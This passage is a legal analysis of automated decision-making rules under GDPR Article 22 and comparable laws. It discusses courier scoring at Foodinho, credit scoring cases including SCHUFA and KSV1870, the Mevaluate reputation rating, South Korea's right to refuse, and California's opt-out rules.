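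Couriers could still complain about customer ratings, but only in general terms, because the app did not show them which customer or order a rating came from. This made it hard to argue that a particular rating was unfair. Foodinho gave the authority no information about how it handled such complaints or about their outcomes.

The second decision also covered couriers who lost access to their accounts. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and imposed 53,861 temporary blocks. Software imposed the blocks automatically, for instance when a document expired or a courier was holding too much cash collected from customers. In cases of suspected fraud, the company suspended the account and gave the courier six days to reply by email. Staff considered any reply, and if none came, the company closed the account.

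This procedure was the company's best evidence of human review. Staff also checked couriers' documents before lifting a block. But the authority found no proof that anyone exercised real judgement in some types of deactivation, such as when the software detected that an account had booked two slots in less than a second. The expert report could not settle the matter because it covered only deactivations linked to an operator's email address, which excluded any that the software had carried out alone.

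The authority concluded that the safeguards were missing for the score, order assignment, account blocks and some disconnections. It did not explain why the manual check before lifting a block did not count as human intervention. It could have cited the standard message, which it criticised elsewhere in the decision for making deactivation sound final and not telling couriers they could have it reversed. The authority imposed a new fine of €5 million on Foodinho.

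### Did the 2021 order change anything?

Foodinho called the second case a "photocopy" of the first and argued that the authority could not punish it twice. The authority answered that the new case concerned a later period and several new practices, including facial recognition. However, the second case did largely repeat the first on the missing safeguards.

A court in Milan annulled the 2021 decision in April 2022, ten months after the authority issued it. Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment in September 2023, and the original decision became final because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court. All the new inspections took place while the annulment was in force, so the repeat finding does not show that Foodinho ignored a binding order. It does show that the company rebuilt its score after the authority had explained what was missing,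 and still did not add an adequate way to challenge the result.

The period after September 2023 is a better test, although most of the evidence comes from Foodinho's own submissions. The order and the proceedings seem to have changed the company's documents more than its treatment of couriers. In early 2024 Foodinho sent the authority revised privacy notices, a risk assessment of the score and new draft messages for couriers who lost their accounts. It also removed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from its system's list of reasons for blocking or deactivating an account, and said it intended to stop rescaling scores within each city. But in November 2024 the authority found that the new messages were still not in use and that Foodinho was still making automated decisions without the required safeguards.

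Labour courts in Palermo and Turin reached similar conclusions about the software. The Palermo court held in 2023 that Foodinho had not proved the human intervention it claimed, and the Turin court found in March 2024 that the score was fully automated. In November 2023 the Palermo court also ruled that three of the score's four criteria were discriminatory: the number of deliveries, work in high-demand hours and missed check-ins. It ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove their effects.

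An employee reviewing one courier's score could have done this only with the authority to depart from the formula. The reviewer could have added a delivery that the system had failed to count. But the high-demand hours were mostly Saturday and Sunday evenings, and a courier who could not work then would have had a low score even if every entry was correct.

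## Credit scores and refused contracts in Germany and Austria

Foodinho both calculated and used its couriers' scores, but in consumer credit one company usually calculates the score and another refuses the contract. Each can then say the other is responsible when an applicant asks for reasons. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed most of this gap in 2023, when it ruled that some credit scores are themselves solely automated decisions. German and Austrian authorities have acted mainly against companies that failed to explain their refusals. In 2025, however, the Austrian authority also ruled on the contract exemption, allowing an energy supplier to refuse customers by software because the company received thousands of applications a month.

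### When one company scores and another refuses

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has, for example in repaying loans.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused the claimant a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts. In October 2018 she complained to the supervisory authority of the German state of Hesse, which refused to act. She then sued, and the administrative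 court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself fall under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden judges had noticed that if SCHUFA's score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to explain an automated refusal, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in the law and make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

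The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. An agency that calculates a score by software makes a solely automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in making, performing or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the CJEU concluded that the score significantly affected the applicant.

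The ruling probably covers some refusals that a bank employee signs. If the employee almost always refuses applicants with low scores, the bank draws strongly on the scores, and the agency has made a solely automated decision before the employee sees the file. The bank's own refusal might still fall outside Article 22 if the employee really considered the case, but the agency would need an exemption for its decision.

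Credit agencies will find an exemption hard to obtain. They generally have no contract with the people they score, which rules out the contract exemption, and the applicant in the SCHUFA case had not dealt with the agency until after she was refused credit. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis in German law, Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It requires, among other things, that the data be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and that a score not rest on addresses alone. The court seriously doubted that this met the exemption for decisions authorised by law, since the paragraph regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies calculate them.

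The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but held that any law authorising automated decisions, not only one on credit, must include at least the three rights in Article 22(3). The article itself requires those rights only under the contract and consent exemptions. People are therefore entitled to human review on request under all three exemptions, but Paragraph 31 does not provide that right.

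### How much reliance is enough?

The CJEU did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. German civil courts have been fairly generous to applicants. One held in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) that the score must be an essential criterion for the company's decision but need not be the only reason for it. The same ruling allows people to seek an injunction against an agency without first persuading a supervisory authority to act. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption helps applicants because, like the Dutch drivers, they can rarely see how a company reaches its decisions.

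Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held in June 2026 that the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision that affected the person. A person had asked a credit agency to explain its scoring, and it emerged that a mail-order company had looked up the person's score in April 2019. The lower court found that such a lookup could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, and considered that possibility sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the lower court had not established whether there was a concrete decision.

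The obstacle for that person is the scope of the law, not an exemption. The requirement is reasonable where nobody has refused anything. It is harder on a shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice and may not realise that a company has made a decision.

Such lookups are common. The Austrian data protection campaign group noyb asked people to request their data from the credit agency CRIF. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports more than 40,000 queries about some 2,400 people, or around 17 each, in which CRIF passed on over 28,000 scores. The participants were not a random sample, since they had responded to a campaign about credit scoring, and the figures do not show how many queries ended in a refusal.

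### Why a refused applicant needs an explanation

In another Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer obtained an order for the agency to explain its logic, and an Austrian court upheld her right to an explanation in October 2019. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the information she received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment had apparently found that she could not be relied on to make the monthly payments.

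She could hardly contest the refusal on this basis, because the explanation gave her nothing to correct. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people use their rights to state their view and contest the result. Those rights do not fully serve their purpose if people have to use them before they can understand the reasons for the decision.

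The CJEU therefore recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A company cannot satisfy it with a mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because most people could not use either. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. For a credit score, the CJEU suggested that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If an agency tells an applicant that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2021, and not just that payment history matters, she can check for a mistake and produce the receipt if she paid.

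Credit agencies often claim that their formulas are trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. An Austrian court applied the ruling in August 2025 and rejected an agency's secrecy defence, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

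These rights have been slow to take effect. The phone customer won a final judgment in 2019 but was still in court more than five years later over whether the agency had complied. In the SCHUFA case, the Hesse authority had considered the company's answers to the claimant sufficient, according to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce. In November 2025, seven years after her complaint, the Wiesbaden court ruled for her and required SCHUFA to give her an individual explanation of the factors behind her score of 85.96%, as PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports. The explanation could show her what had gone wrong but would not get her the loan, and SCHUFA said it had long since erased the score.

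### Two fines for unexplained refusals

Two German authorities have fined financial companies over automated refusals of credit cards. The Berlin authority announced a fine of €300,000 against a bank in May 2023, before the SCHUFA ruling. The bank had used an online form to ask a customer about his income, occupation and personal details. Its algorithm rejected him, and the bank gave no specific reason, although he had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring method in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. The authority found that he could not meaningfully challenge the refusal without this information. It held that the bank had breached its duties of transparency and access, as well as Article 22(3).

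In a similar case in Hamburg, a financial company's algorithms rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit, without human involvement, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). When the applicants asked for reasons, the company gave inadequate answers, which the blog datenschutz notizen describes as boilerplate. Hamburg's data protection authority fined the company €492,000 for breaching its duties to provide information and access, after reducing the amount because the company had cooperated.

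Neither authority penalised the automation itself. The Berlin authority applied Article 22(3), and so treated the bank's refusal as one that the contract or consent exemption could cover. The published accounts of the Hamburg case contain no ruling on an exemption. The companies could apparently keep using software to refuse applicants, provided they explained the refusals properly.

In both cases, the rejected applicants had good credit. The algorithms may have used wrong data, or the companies may have had legitimate criteria unrelated to creditworthiness. An applicant who does not know the reason for the rejection can give a reviewer little useful information, and may well decide that requesting a review is pointless.

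### An energy contract refused within a minute

The Austrian authority dealt with the exemptions directly in September 2025. Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) concerns a man who hired a service to arrange his electricity and gas contracts. On 17 October 2023 the service applied on his behalf to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier. Within one minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit.

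In that minute, the supplier's software had requested his "RiskIndicator" from the credit agency KSV1870. A higher score means a greater risk of payment problems. According to his complaint, his score was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggests that its software automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more.

KSV1870 argued that it had only supplied a score and had no say in whom the supplier accepted. The authority applied the SCHUFA ruling and found that the score was a decisive criterion for the refusal, and possibly the only one. KSV1870 also objected that the refusal came a few weeks before that ruling, but the objection failed because the CJEU's interpretation of a law normally applies from the date the law took effect.

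KSV1870 therefore needed an exemption, but none applied. The man had not consented, and he and the agency had no contract and had not planned one. The Austrian trade rules that allow credit agencies to operate do not authorise them to make automated decisions about people. The authority found a breach of Article 22 and prohibited the agency from calculating scores from this man's data for solely automated decisions unless he consents, but the ban does not cover anyone else. noyb (2025), which represented him, pointed out that the decision was not final and expected the companies to appeal.

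Unsere Wasserkraft first argued that the refusal had no significant effect, because the man found another supplier. The authority disagreed, because he had spent time and money getting a worse contract and energy for a home is a basic need. It also considered cancelling a contract one minute after it was concluded to be a legal effect.

The authority did accept the supplier's second argument, the contract exemption. It reasoned that a prudent company checks whether customers can pay before supplying them on credit. The supplier could in theory ask new customers to pay in advance, but this would probably make it less competitive. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Checking even 6,000 by hand would take 3,000 hours a month at 30 minutes each, which the authority called a deliberately low estimate. This would require about 18 full-time employees, which the authority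 considered economically unreasonable.

The contract exemption therefore did displace a prior human decision in this case, which it had not clearly done in the Dutch cases.

### Was the later review good enough?

After the man objected, Unsere Wasserkraft offered him a contract on a different, more expensive tariff. The offer came on 10 January 2024, twelve weeks after the refusal, and by then he had signed with a competitor. He had sent the supplier a request for information on 15 December, so he was probably responsible for some of the delay. The authority held that the supplier had given him a chance to state his case and had respected all his rights under Article 22(3).

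He had also argued that these rights came too late if he could use them only after a refusal. The authority replied that nobody would want to challenge a decision in their favour, so the rights made sense only after a negative one. It overlooked the possibility of a provisional refusal, which the European Commission had suggested for loans in 1992. The wording of Article 22(3) does not require a provisional refusal, but it would greatly help an applicant for household energy, who needs a supplier and will take the next offer.

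The finding on Article 22(3) is also hard to reconcile with what the authority said about explanations. The authority found that both companies had breached their duties to provide information. KSV1870 had told the man that a factor could affect his score positively, negatively or not at all. The authority dismissed this as trivial because no other effect is conceivable, and concluded that he could not effectively put his case against the score. The supplier had explained even less and referred him to the agency, yet the authority found that the supplier had respected his right to put his case and contest the refusal. The CJEU had held seven months earlier that this right depends on understanding the reasons.

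The authority ordered both companies to explain the score within four weeks, in terms an average person could understand. They had to name the data and statistical principles behind it, show how each input affected it, and describe the possible consequences for a contract. This should help the man understand what happened to him, though it would have been more useful in October 2023.

It is hard to judge whether the supplier's review was meaningful. Someone at the company could evidently offer him a contract despite his score, so the reviewer had at least some discretion. But the authority did not consider what the reviewer had looked at, or whether the reviewer could have given him the original tariff.

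The man got a more effective correction from the credit agency, KSV1870. In February 2024 he wrote to the agency that he would go to court to have wrong or incomplete data corrected. An employee then checked his score by hand and improved it. After that, according to noyb's *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, he could have had the contract without difficulty. The supplier owed him human intervention, but the person best able to correct his score worked for the agency. A right to review at the supplier will often be of limited use if its staff cannot question the score they receive.

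The decision also has an odd result. Unsere Wasserkraft may refuse customers automatically on the basis of a decisive score, but KSV1870 may not calculate the score for that purpose without the customer's consent. The supplier could rate customers itself, since it has, or is about to have, a contract with them. It could also give the agency's score less weight, so that it no longer counted as a decision. That would probably mean having a person consider other evidence in doubtful cases, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary.

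### Necessary for the contract, or for the business?

Companies have good arguments for automating these decisions. Software gives a decision while the customer is still on the website, and it can handle thousands of applications at little extra cost. It also gives the same result for the same data, whereas two loan officers may disagree about the same file, or one may be stricter on a bad day.

Under the strict reading of "necessary", speed and consistency do little to justify an automated decision. They may improve the service, but a company can still lend money or supply electricity without them. A consistent formula also repeats its mistakes for everyone with the same data. In the CRIF scores that noyb collected, men received significantly worse ratings than women, as did people in cities compared with people in the countryside. These gaps might reflect real differences in how people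 pay their bills, but a man in Vienna who has always paid on time still gets the lower score.

Volume is the strongest of the three arguments, because people cannot do the work once there are too many cases. The Austrian authority relied on it and so applied the practical reading, asking what effort it could reasonably expect of this business. It rejected prepayment as an alternative because of competition, although under a strict test, it would matter only whether prepayment works and intrudes less on the customer. In the supplier's favour, many customers would no doubt prefer an automated check to paying in advance, but the supplier could have offered prepayment only to those with poor scores.

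The staffing calculation is also open to challenge because it assumes that an employee would have to check every application. According to the German commentary on Article 22, a company can let software approve an application exactly as the customer made it, so a person would be needed only for the refusals. The authority did not estimate the number of refusals. If the software rejected one in ten of 6,000 applications a month, staff would have 600 files to read. At 30 minutes each, this would take 300 hours, or less than two full-time jobs. Even if the supplier received 10,000 applications a month and rejected a fifth, it would need about six people. That staffing might still be a burden for a small company with thin margins, but it is much harder to say that there was no realistic alternative.

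In May 2026, the administrative court in Berlin read "necessary" much more strictly in a case about a company that leased solar systems for 20 years or sold them in instalments over up to 25 years. According to PPC Land, a man signed a form after a first sales call in April 2024. The company then obtained his SCHUFA score, and a month later it told him that it could not offer him a contract because of the score. The Berlin authority reprimanded the company, which went to court and lost.

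The court had to decide whether the credit check was "necessary" for steps before a contract under Article 6(1)(b), the provision on processing data for contracts. It followed the CJEU's case law on that provision, which requires the processing to be objectively indispensable. The ruling was not on Article 22. The company had a review department that considered applications under written guidelines, so the case did not depend on whether software alone had refused the man.

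The court accepted that a business financing an expensive system for decades has a legitimate interest in checking credit, and that it makes sense to do so before sending a technician to inspect the roof. But the company had previously run the check after the technician's visit, so the court concluded that checking before the visit could not be indispensable. The company could not rely on its legitimate interests instead, because it still told customers in its privacy notice that the check would come later.

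If the same test applied to Article 22(2)(a), a bank's past use of loan officers would count against it. The Berlin judgment does not settle this, because it concerns a different provision and a question of timing. A court could also reasonably hold that what worked for a few hundred applications no longer works for ten thousand.

Unsere Wasserkraft's June privacy notice, *Datenschutzhinweise* (2026), says that trained employees now check applicants by hand before the company concludes a contract. They look for unpaid bills in the records of current and former customers across its corporate group. The company no longer consults credit agencies for this purpose and states that it makes no decisions under Article 22. Customers can question a refusal and the reasons for it.

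Less than a year after the authority found that the supplier could not realistically assess its applicants except by software, the company said that its staff were assessing them. This does not quite show that the authority was wrong, because the staff carry out a smaller check. Looking up a name in the group's own records takes far less than 30 minutes, and it reveals nothing about people who have never been customers. The notice gives no reason for the change and no figure for how many applications the company now receives. The company may have concluded that a smaller check was good enough, or that the ban on KSV1870 made the old one too risky.

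Still, the change poses a problem for the practical reading. The authority had found a full manual credit check too expensive compared with automation, but had not considered whether a simpler check that the supplier's staff had time to carry out would be enough. Under the strict reading, the supplier would have had to rule out this option before using the exemption. The CJEU did not decide which reading is correct in either of its two scoring judgments, and the EU's legislators may settle the question first in their pending revision of the GDPR.

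## Consent as an exemption: an Italian reputation score and South Korean law

A company that cannot show that automation is necessary for a contract may still ask people to consent to it. The consent exemption has no necessity test, but its conditions are strict, and companies struggle to meet them where automated decisions matter most, as with jobs, credit and benefits. Someone who validly consents under the GDPR can still ask for human review afterwards, but in South Korea consent removes the right to refuse an automated decision, and with it the law's clearest guarantee of human review.

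### What explicit consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. Article 22 also requires it to be explicit. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *When can we carry out this type of processing?* that this means the person expressly confirms it, for example by filling in an electronic form or sending an email. That guidance is under review because UK law changed in 2025. The request for consent must also explain that the decision will be entirely automated. A box agreeing to "the processing of my data for recruitment" would not be enough, because an applicant could tick it and still expect someone to read her application.

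The hardest condition to meet is usually that consent must be free. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, especially if the controller is a public authority. Someone claiming housing benefit, for example, has no other office to apply to. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but she is unlikely to want to start by refusing a prospective employer's request.

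Take-it-or-leave-it terms can also undermine consent. Under Article 7(4), it counts against consent if a company makes a contract conditional on data processing that the contract does not need. A lender that needs automation to provide a loan can rely on the contract exemption instead of consent. If the automation is unnecessary, insisting that the borrower consent to it casts doubt on whether they agreed freely. The consent exemption therefore mainly suits companies that offer a real choice between software and a person, which is required anyway, according to the German commentary on Article 22. Such a company must keep staff who can decide cases, although it may need only a few if most customers choose the software.

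### What Mevaluate's members agreed to

Italian courts spent years on a related question: can people consent to a score without knowing how the software calculates it?

In *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, examined a web platform planned by the Mevaluate association and two related companies. Members would upload documents about themselves, such as criminal record and tax certificates, diplomas, court rulings and proof of volunteer work. "Reputation consultants" would check that the documents were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a "reputational rating". Other members could look up the rating when choosing a supplier or hiring an employee.

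*Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes the five parts of the rating. Three letters from A to Z cover a person's criminal, tax and civil court records. Two numbers from 0 to 100 cover the rest, one for education and the other for work and civic engagement. The best possible rating is A-A-A-100-100 and the worst is Z-Z-Z-0-0.

Members had to agree that the association could collect and check their documents and show them to other members, who could then extract and reuse them. Their consent also covered documents about pending or future court cases. The association also wanted members to add a clause to their own contracts with workers, contractors and customers. A worker would have to authorise the publication of documents about them, or the employer would not sign the contract. If the worker later withdrew the authorisation, the contract would end.

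The authority banned the project in November 2016, apparently before the platform had processed any user's data. It held that workers could not consent freely under the threat of losing a contract, and that people could not consent freely if they joined only to counter a negative profile someone else had created. The authority also objected that no law provided for such a rating, even though the rating could affect people's dignity and their access to services. Official Italian ratings of companies, by contrast, were based on legislation.

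### Can people consent to a secret method?

The association challenged the ban, and in April 2018 a court in Rome lifted it except for negative profiles of non-members. The court reasoned that private parties were free to set up rating systems and that the members had consented. It did not deny that the algorithm lacked transparency, but thought the market should judge how good the ratings were.

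Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), rejected this reasoning in May 2021. The legal question was whether the members had validly consented, even if the market could decide whether a rating was useful. The court held that joining a platform does not count as accepting an automated assessment if people cannot know the algorithm's "schema esecutivo" (roughly, how it operates) and the elements it takes into account. It also put the burden of proving valid consent on the controller and sent the case back to Rome.

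The 2021 order did not define "schema esecutivo", and the two sides disputed the term for another two years. In June 2022 the Rome court ruled against Mevaluate because members could learn from its rules only which factors counted more or less, not how those factors produced a rating. The court wanted the association to state the "specific weight" of each factor and how the factors interacted.

The Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in October 2023. QuotidianoPiù (2023), an Italian legal and business news service, quotes the court's view that Mevaluate had to describe the algorithm unambiguously and in detail, as a reliable procedure that leads to a result in a finite time. But Mevaluate did not have to show members the mathematics, and members did not have to understand it. The judges also objected to the Rome court's phrase "specific weight", which in physics means the weight of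 a material relative to its volume. This objection is weak, since the Rome court plainly meant how much each factor counted.

Galli agrees that members did not need the formula, but argues that Mevaluate failed the court's own test. Its rules gave more weight to recent events without specifying whether recency was measured in days, months or years. They also weighted civil breaches by seriousness without explaining how to measure it. In Galli's hypothetical example, an offence against a person has a starting value of 10 and a weight of 5, while an offence against public decency has a starting value of 5 and a weight of 10. If the algorithm multiplies the two numbers, both offences contribute 50 points. A member who knew only that the algorithm treated assault as more serious than indecency could not have predicted that the two would count equally.

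Galli describes the 2023 order as definitive, and Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, also treats it as settling the dispute, but QuotidianoPiù reports that the court sent the case back again. Either way, Mevaluate won that appeal. The court did not rule on whether the contract clauses left people free to refuse, which is the question that matters most for workers.

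The 2021 principle still gives people useful protection, and it applies earlier than the right to an explanation in the credit cases. People asked for consent need to understand the method while they can still refuse.

### Would Article 22 have given members a human?

The courts applied Italy's old Privacy Code because the authority had imposed its ban before the GDPR took effect. The Mevaluate rulings are therefore persuasive on what informed consent means, but none of them applied the consent exemption in Article 22.

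Galli considers how the GDPR would have applied. The reputation consultants checked members' entries against their documents but apparently could not correct the calculation, so their work would probably not have counted as meaningful human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling came two months after the last Mevaluate order. Under that ruling, Article 22 would probably cover the rating itself if, for example, an employer turned away every applicant whose criminal record rating was below A.

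Mevaluate might then have avoided the argument about consent to the scoring. Unlike SCHUFA, it had a contract with the members it scored, and they had asked for a rating. Galli thinks Mevaluate could have relied on the contract exemption to calculate the rating, though it would still have needed consent to publish it. It would also have had to let members obtain human intervention and contest the result. A member could have asked a person to reconsider how the algorithm had treated a 20-year-old conviction. The consultants' document checks did not provide for this.

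### South Korea's right to refuse

South Korea's rules on automated decisions, which took effect in March 2024, do not prohibit such decisions in advance. Under Article 37-2 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (English version by the Korea Legislation Research Institute), people can object to a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. This right to refuse does not cover automatic decisions by administrative authorities, which are governed by another law.

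If someone refuses an automated decision, KLRI's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* requires the controller either to stop applying the decision or to have a person process the case again, unless the controller has a compelling reason to do neither.

But the right does not apply if the decision was made on one of three grounds in Article 15(1) of the Act:

- the person consented;
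- a statute specifically provides for it, or a legal obligation makes it unavoidable;
- it is necessary for steps the person requested in making or performing a contract.

With these exemptions, the right to refuse likely covers few decisions by private companies. A lender or employer normally deals with people who have applied for something, so it can often cite consent or a prospective contract. The right mainly applies where a company relies on its own legitimate interests, which must be "manifestly superior" to the person's rights. It also applies to some work by public institutions and in certain emergencies.

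According to the law firm Shin & Kim's note on the decree, *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024), consent or a contract prevents a person from refusing an automated decision only if the consent form or contract clearly told them in advance that one would be made. The Act does not state this condition. South Korea's data protection regulator issued criteria for restricting the right to refuse in September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*.

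People who lose the right to refuse can still ask for an explanation or a review. The explanation must cover the result, the main types of data, how they affected the decision and the procedure. People who ask for a review can submit their opinion or additional information. The controller must consider whether to take it into account and must tell them the outcome. Controllers have 30 days to respond and can extend this twice, by up to 30 days each time, for a total of up to 90 days. The decree lists reprocessing by a person only as a response to refusal and does not require a human to carry out the review.

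### A job rejection under both laws

Suppose a woman applies online for a warehouse job, ticks a box consenting to an automated decision and is rejected ten minutes later. The software missed her forklift licence because she had uploaded it as a photograph.

In the EU, her consent is probably invalid if she could not apply without ticking the box. The employer would then have to rely on the contract exemption, perhaps by arguing that it had received too many applications for people to read. If she could have chosen a human assessment at no disadvantage but did not, the consent exemption probably applies. She can still insist that a person with the authority to change the result look at her application, if the rejection significantly affects her.

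In South Korea, a job applicant cannot refuse an automated decision if the form clearly announced it. She can ask why the software rejected her and, if it found no licence, send a better copy. The employer must then tell her whether it has taken the licence into account, but it could apparently comply by running the same software again.

That may be enough if the problem was a missing document and the job is still open. It would help much less if the software had marked her down for the two years she spent out of work caring for her father. The program may be unable to take that reason into account, whereas a person with enough authority could disregard the gap. As a direct result of South Korea's exemption, ticking the box lost her the guaranteed human reconsideration that she might have had if the employer had relied on its legitimate interests instead.

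Neither law covers every rejection. Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era* describes the Korean rule as applying to final decisions made without human intervention. If software only ranked the applicants and a recruiter chose among them, the woman would probably have no claim under Article 37-2, regardless of which boxes she had ticked.

Withdrawing consent would not help her much in South Korea either. Under Article 37, the employer would normally have to take steps such as destroying her data, which would end her application without anyone reconsidering it. The German commentary on the GDPR is more helpful, because it treats withdrawing consent after a decision as a challenge to that decision.

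### The case for letting people consent

A good argument for the consent exemption is that adults make riskier choices than letting software assess a job application. Some applicants would rather have an answer tonight than wait two weeks for a recruiter, and those who have experienced prejudice in interviews may trust a program more than a person. The Rome court's 2018 judgment rested on a similar respect for private choice. A good Mevaluate rating might have helped a worker with a spotless record but no connections.

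Critics usually reply that people rarely make such a choice in any real sense. Orlando (2024), an Italian legal scholar, points to "consent fatigue" and to data processing so hard to understand that consent may lose its function. An applicant who has already filled in many forms that week will probably tick whatever box lets her continue.

Even a well-informed choice does not justify the Korean rule. People consent before they know the result, when a right to human review seems to have little value. Someone who chose software for its speed already has her fast decision by the time she could ask for a review. Respect for her choice is a reason to let software decide first, as the GDPR does, but hardly a reason to deny her human review afterwards. The employer does save the cost of reviews, and might offer fewer fast decisions if it had to provide them, but that justifies the rule by cost rather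 than by her autonomy.

### Why there are so few decisions

Enforcement decisions on the consent exemption are rare. In the EU, this is probably because companies gain little from using it. A company that can use the contract exemption instead does not have to provide a human alternative, and its customers cannot end the exemption by withdrawing consent. Other companies, such as Uber, deny that their decisions are automated. Authorities can also fine a company on simpler grounds, such as a poor explanation or missing safeguards, without deciding whether anyone consented freely.

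South Korea appears to have published no sanctions under Article 37-2 since it took effect, although there may be some that are hard to find outside Korean records. The regulator does enforce consent rules in other areas. In December 2024 it fined insurers a total of about 9.2 billion won for collecting data without valid consent and using it for marketing, according to two lawyers, 김 and 이, in *보험회사의 개인정보보호법 위반 과징금 관련 시사점과 대응방안* (2025). Shin & Kim's *개정 「개인정보 보호법」 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026) reports that amendments due to take effect in September 2026 mainly concern data breaches, certification and higher fines. They do not seem to change Article 37-2.

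The lack of Korean cases is weak evidence of how well the right works, because the rules are new and the exemptions may also prevent cases from arising. An employer that rejects a request for human reconsideration breaks no rule if the applicant has validly consented, so the regulator has nothing to punish.

In the EU, credit agencies may rely more on the consent exemption because they can rarely use the contract exemption. An energy supplier might ask every new customer to consent to an agency's score. If the supplier turned away those who refused, a court would have to decide whether customers who needed electricity had consented freely.

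## California and Colorado: exceptions to opting out and to appeal

South Koreans who consent to an automated decision lose the right to refuse it. California will let people opt out of such decisions in advance, but a business can avoid the opt-out by offering a human appeal, and for some hiring and work decisions it does not have to offer either. Colorado's new law lets people who have been turned down ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both states' rules apply from 1 January 2027, so nobody has used these rights yet.

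### When California's rules apply

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its regulations in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law. They cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay, including work as an independent contractor. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law applies to a business only if it has about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing it. A landlord with forty apartments would normally be exempt.

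The rules also apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. They do not cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This is close to the test that European regulators apply under Article 22. But the business is the first to judge whether its staff meet the test. If it decides that they do, it sends no notice, and an applicant may never learn of a score they might have questioned.

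The CPPA's earlier draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, such as by ranking applicants for a recruiter to review in order. The final definition, quoted by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, requires the software to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Business groups had opposed the earlier draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected, among other things, that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

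### California's exceptions to the opt-out

If no exception applies, the business must tell people about the software before using it and let them opt out. It then needs another way to decide about those who do, which almost has to involve a person, since the regulations define the technology by its lack of human involvement. Opting out therefore gets someone a human decision from the start, which Article 22 in principle guarantees without anyone having to ask.

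According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a business does not have to let people opt out of automated decisions if it offers and clearly describes a way to appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision. People then can't insist that a human make the initial decision, but they can ask for a human to review it afterwards, much as under the GDPR's contract exemption. A European company relying on that exemption has to show that automation is necessary, while a Californian one only has to offer the appeal. Many businesses will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out, because they then need staff only for the people who appeal, and applicants whom the software accepts have no reason to.

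The business has to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but it need not offer both. If it offers the opt-out, an applicant who ignored the notice probably has no right to appeal after the software rejects her. Under the GDPR, she could still ask for human review at that point.

In hiring and admissions, a business can refuse both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant cannot make anyone reconsider her application, but she still has the right to find out what the system was for, how it processed her data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This information might help her bring a discrimination complaint.

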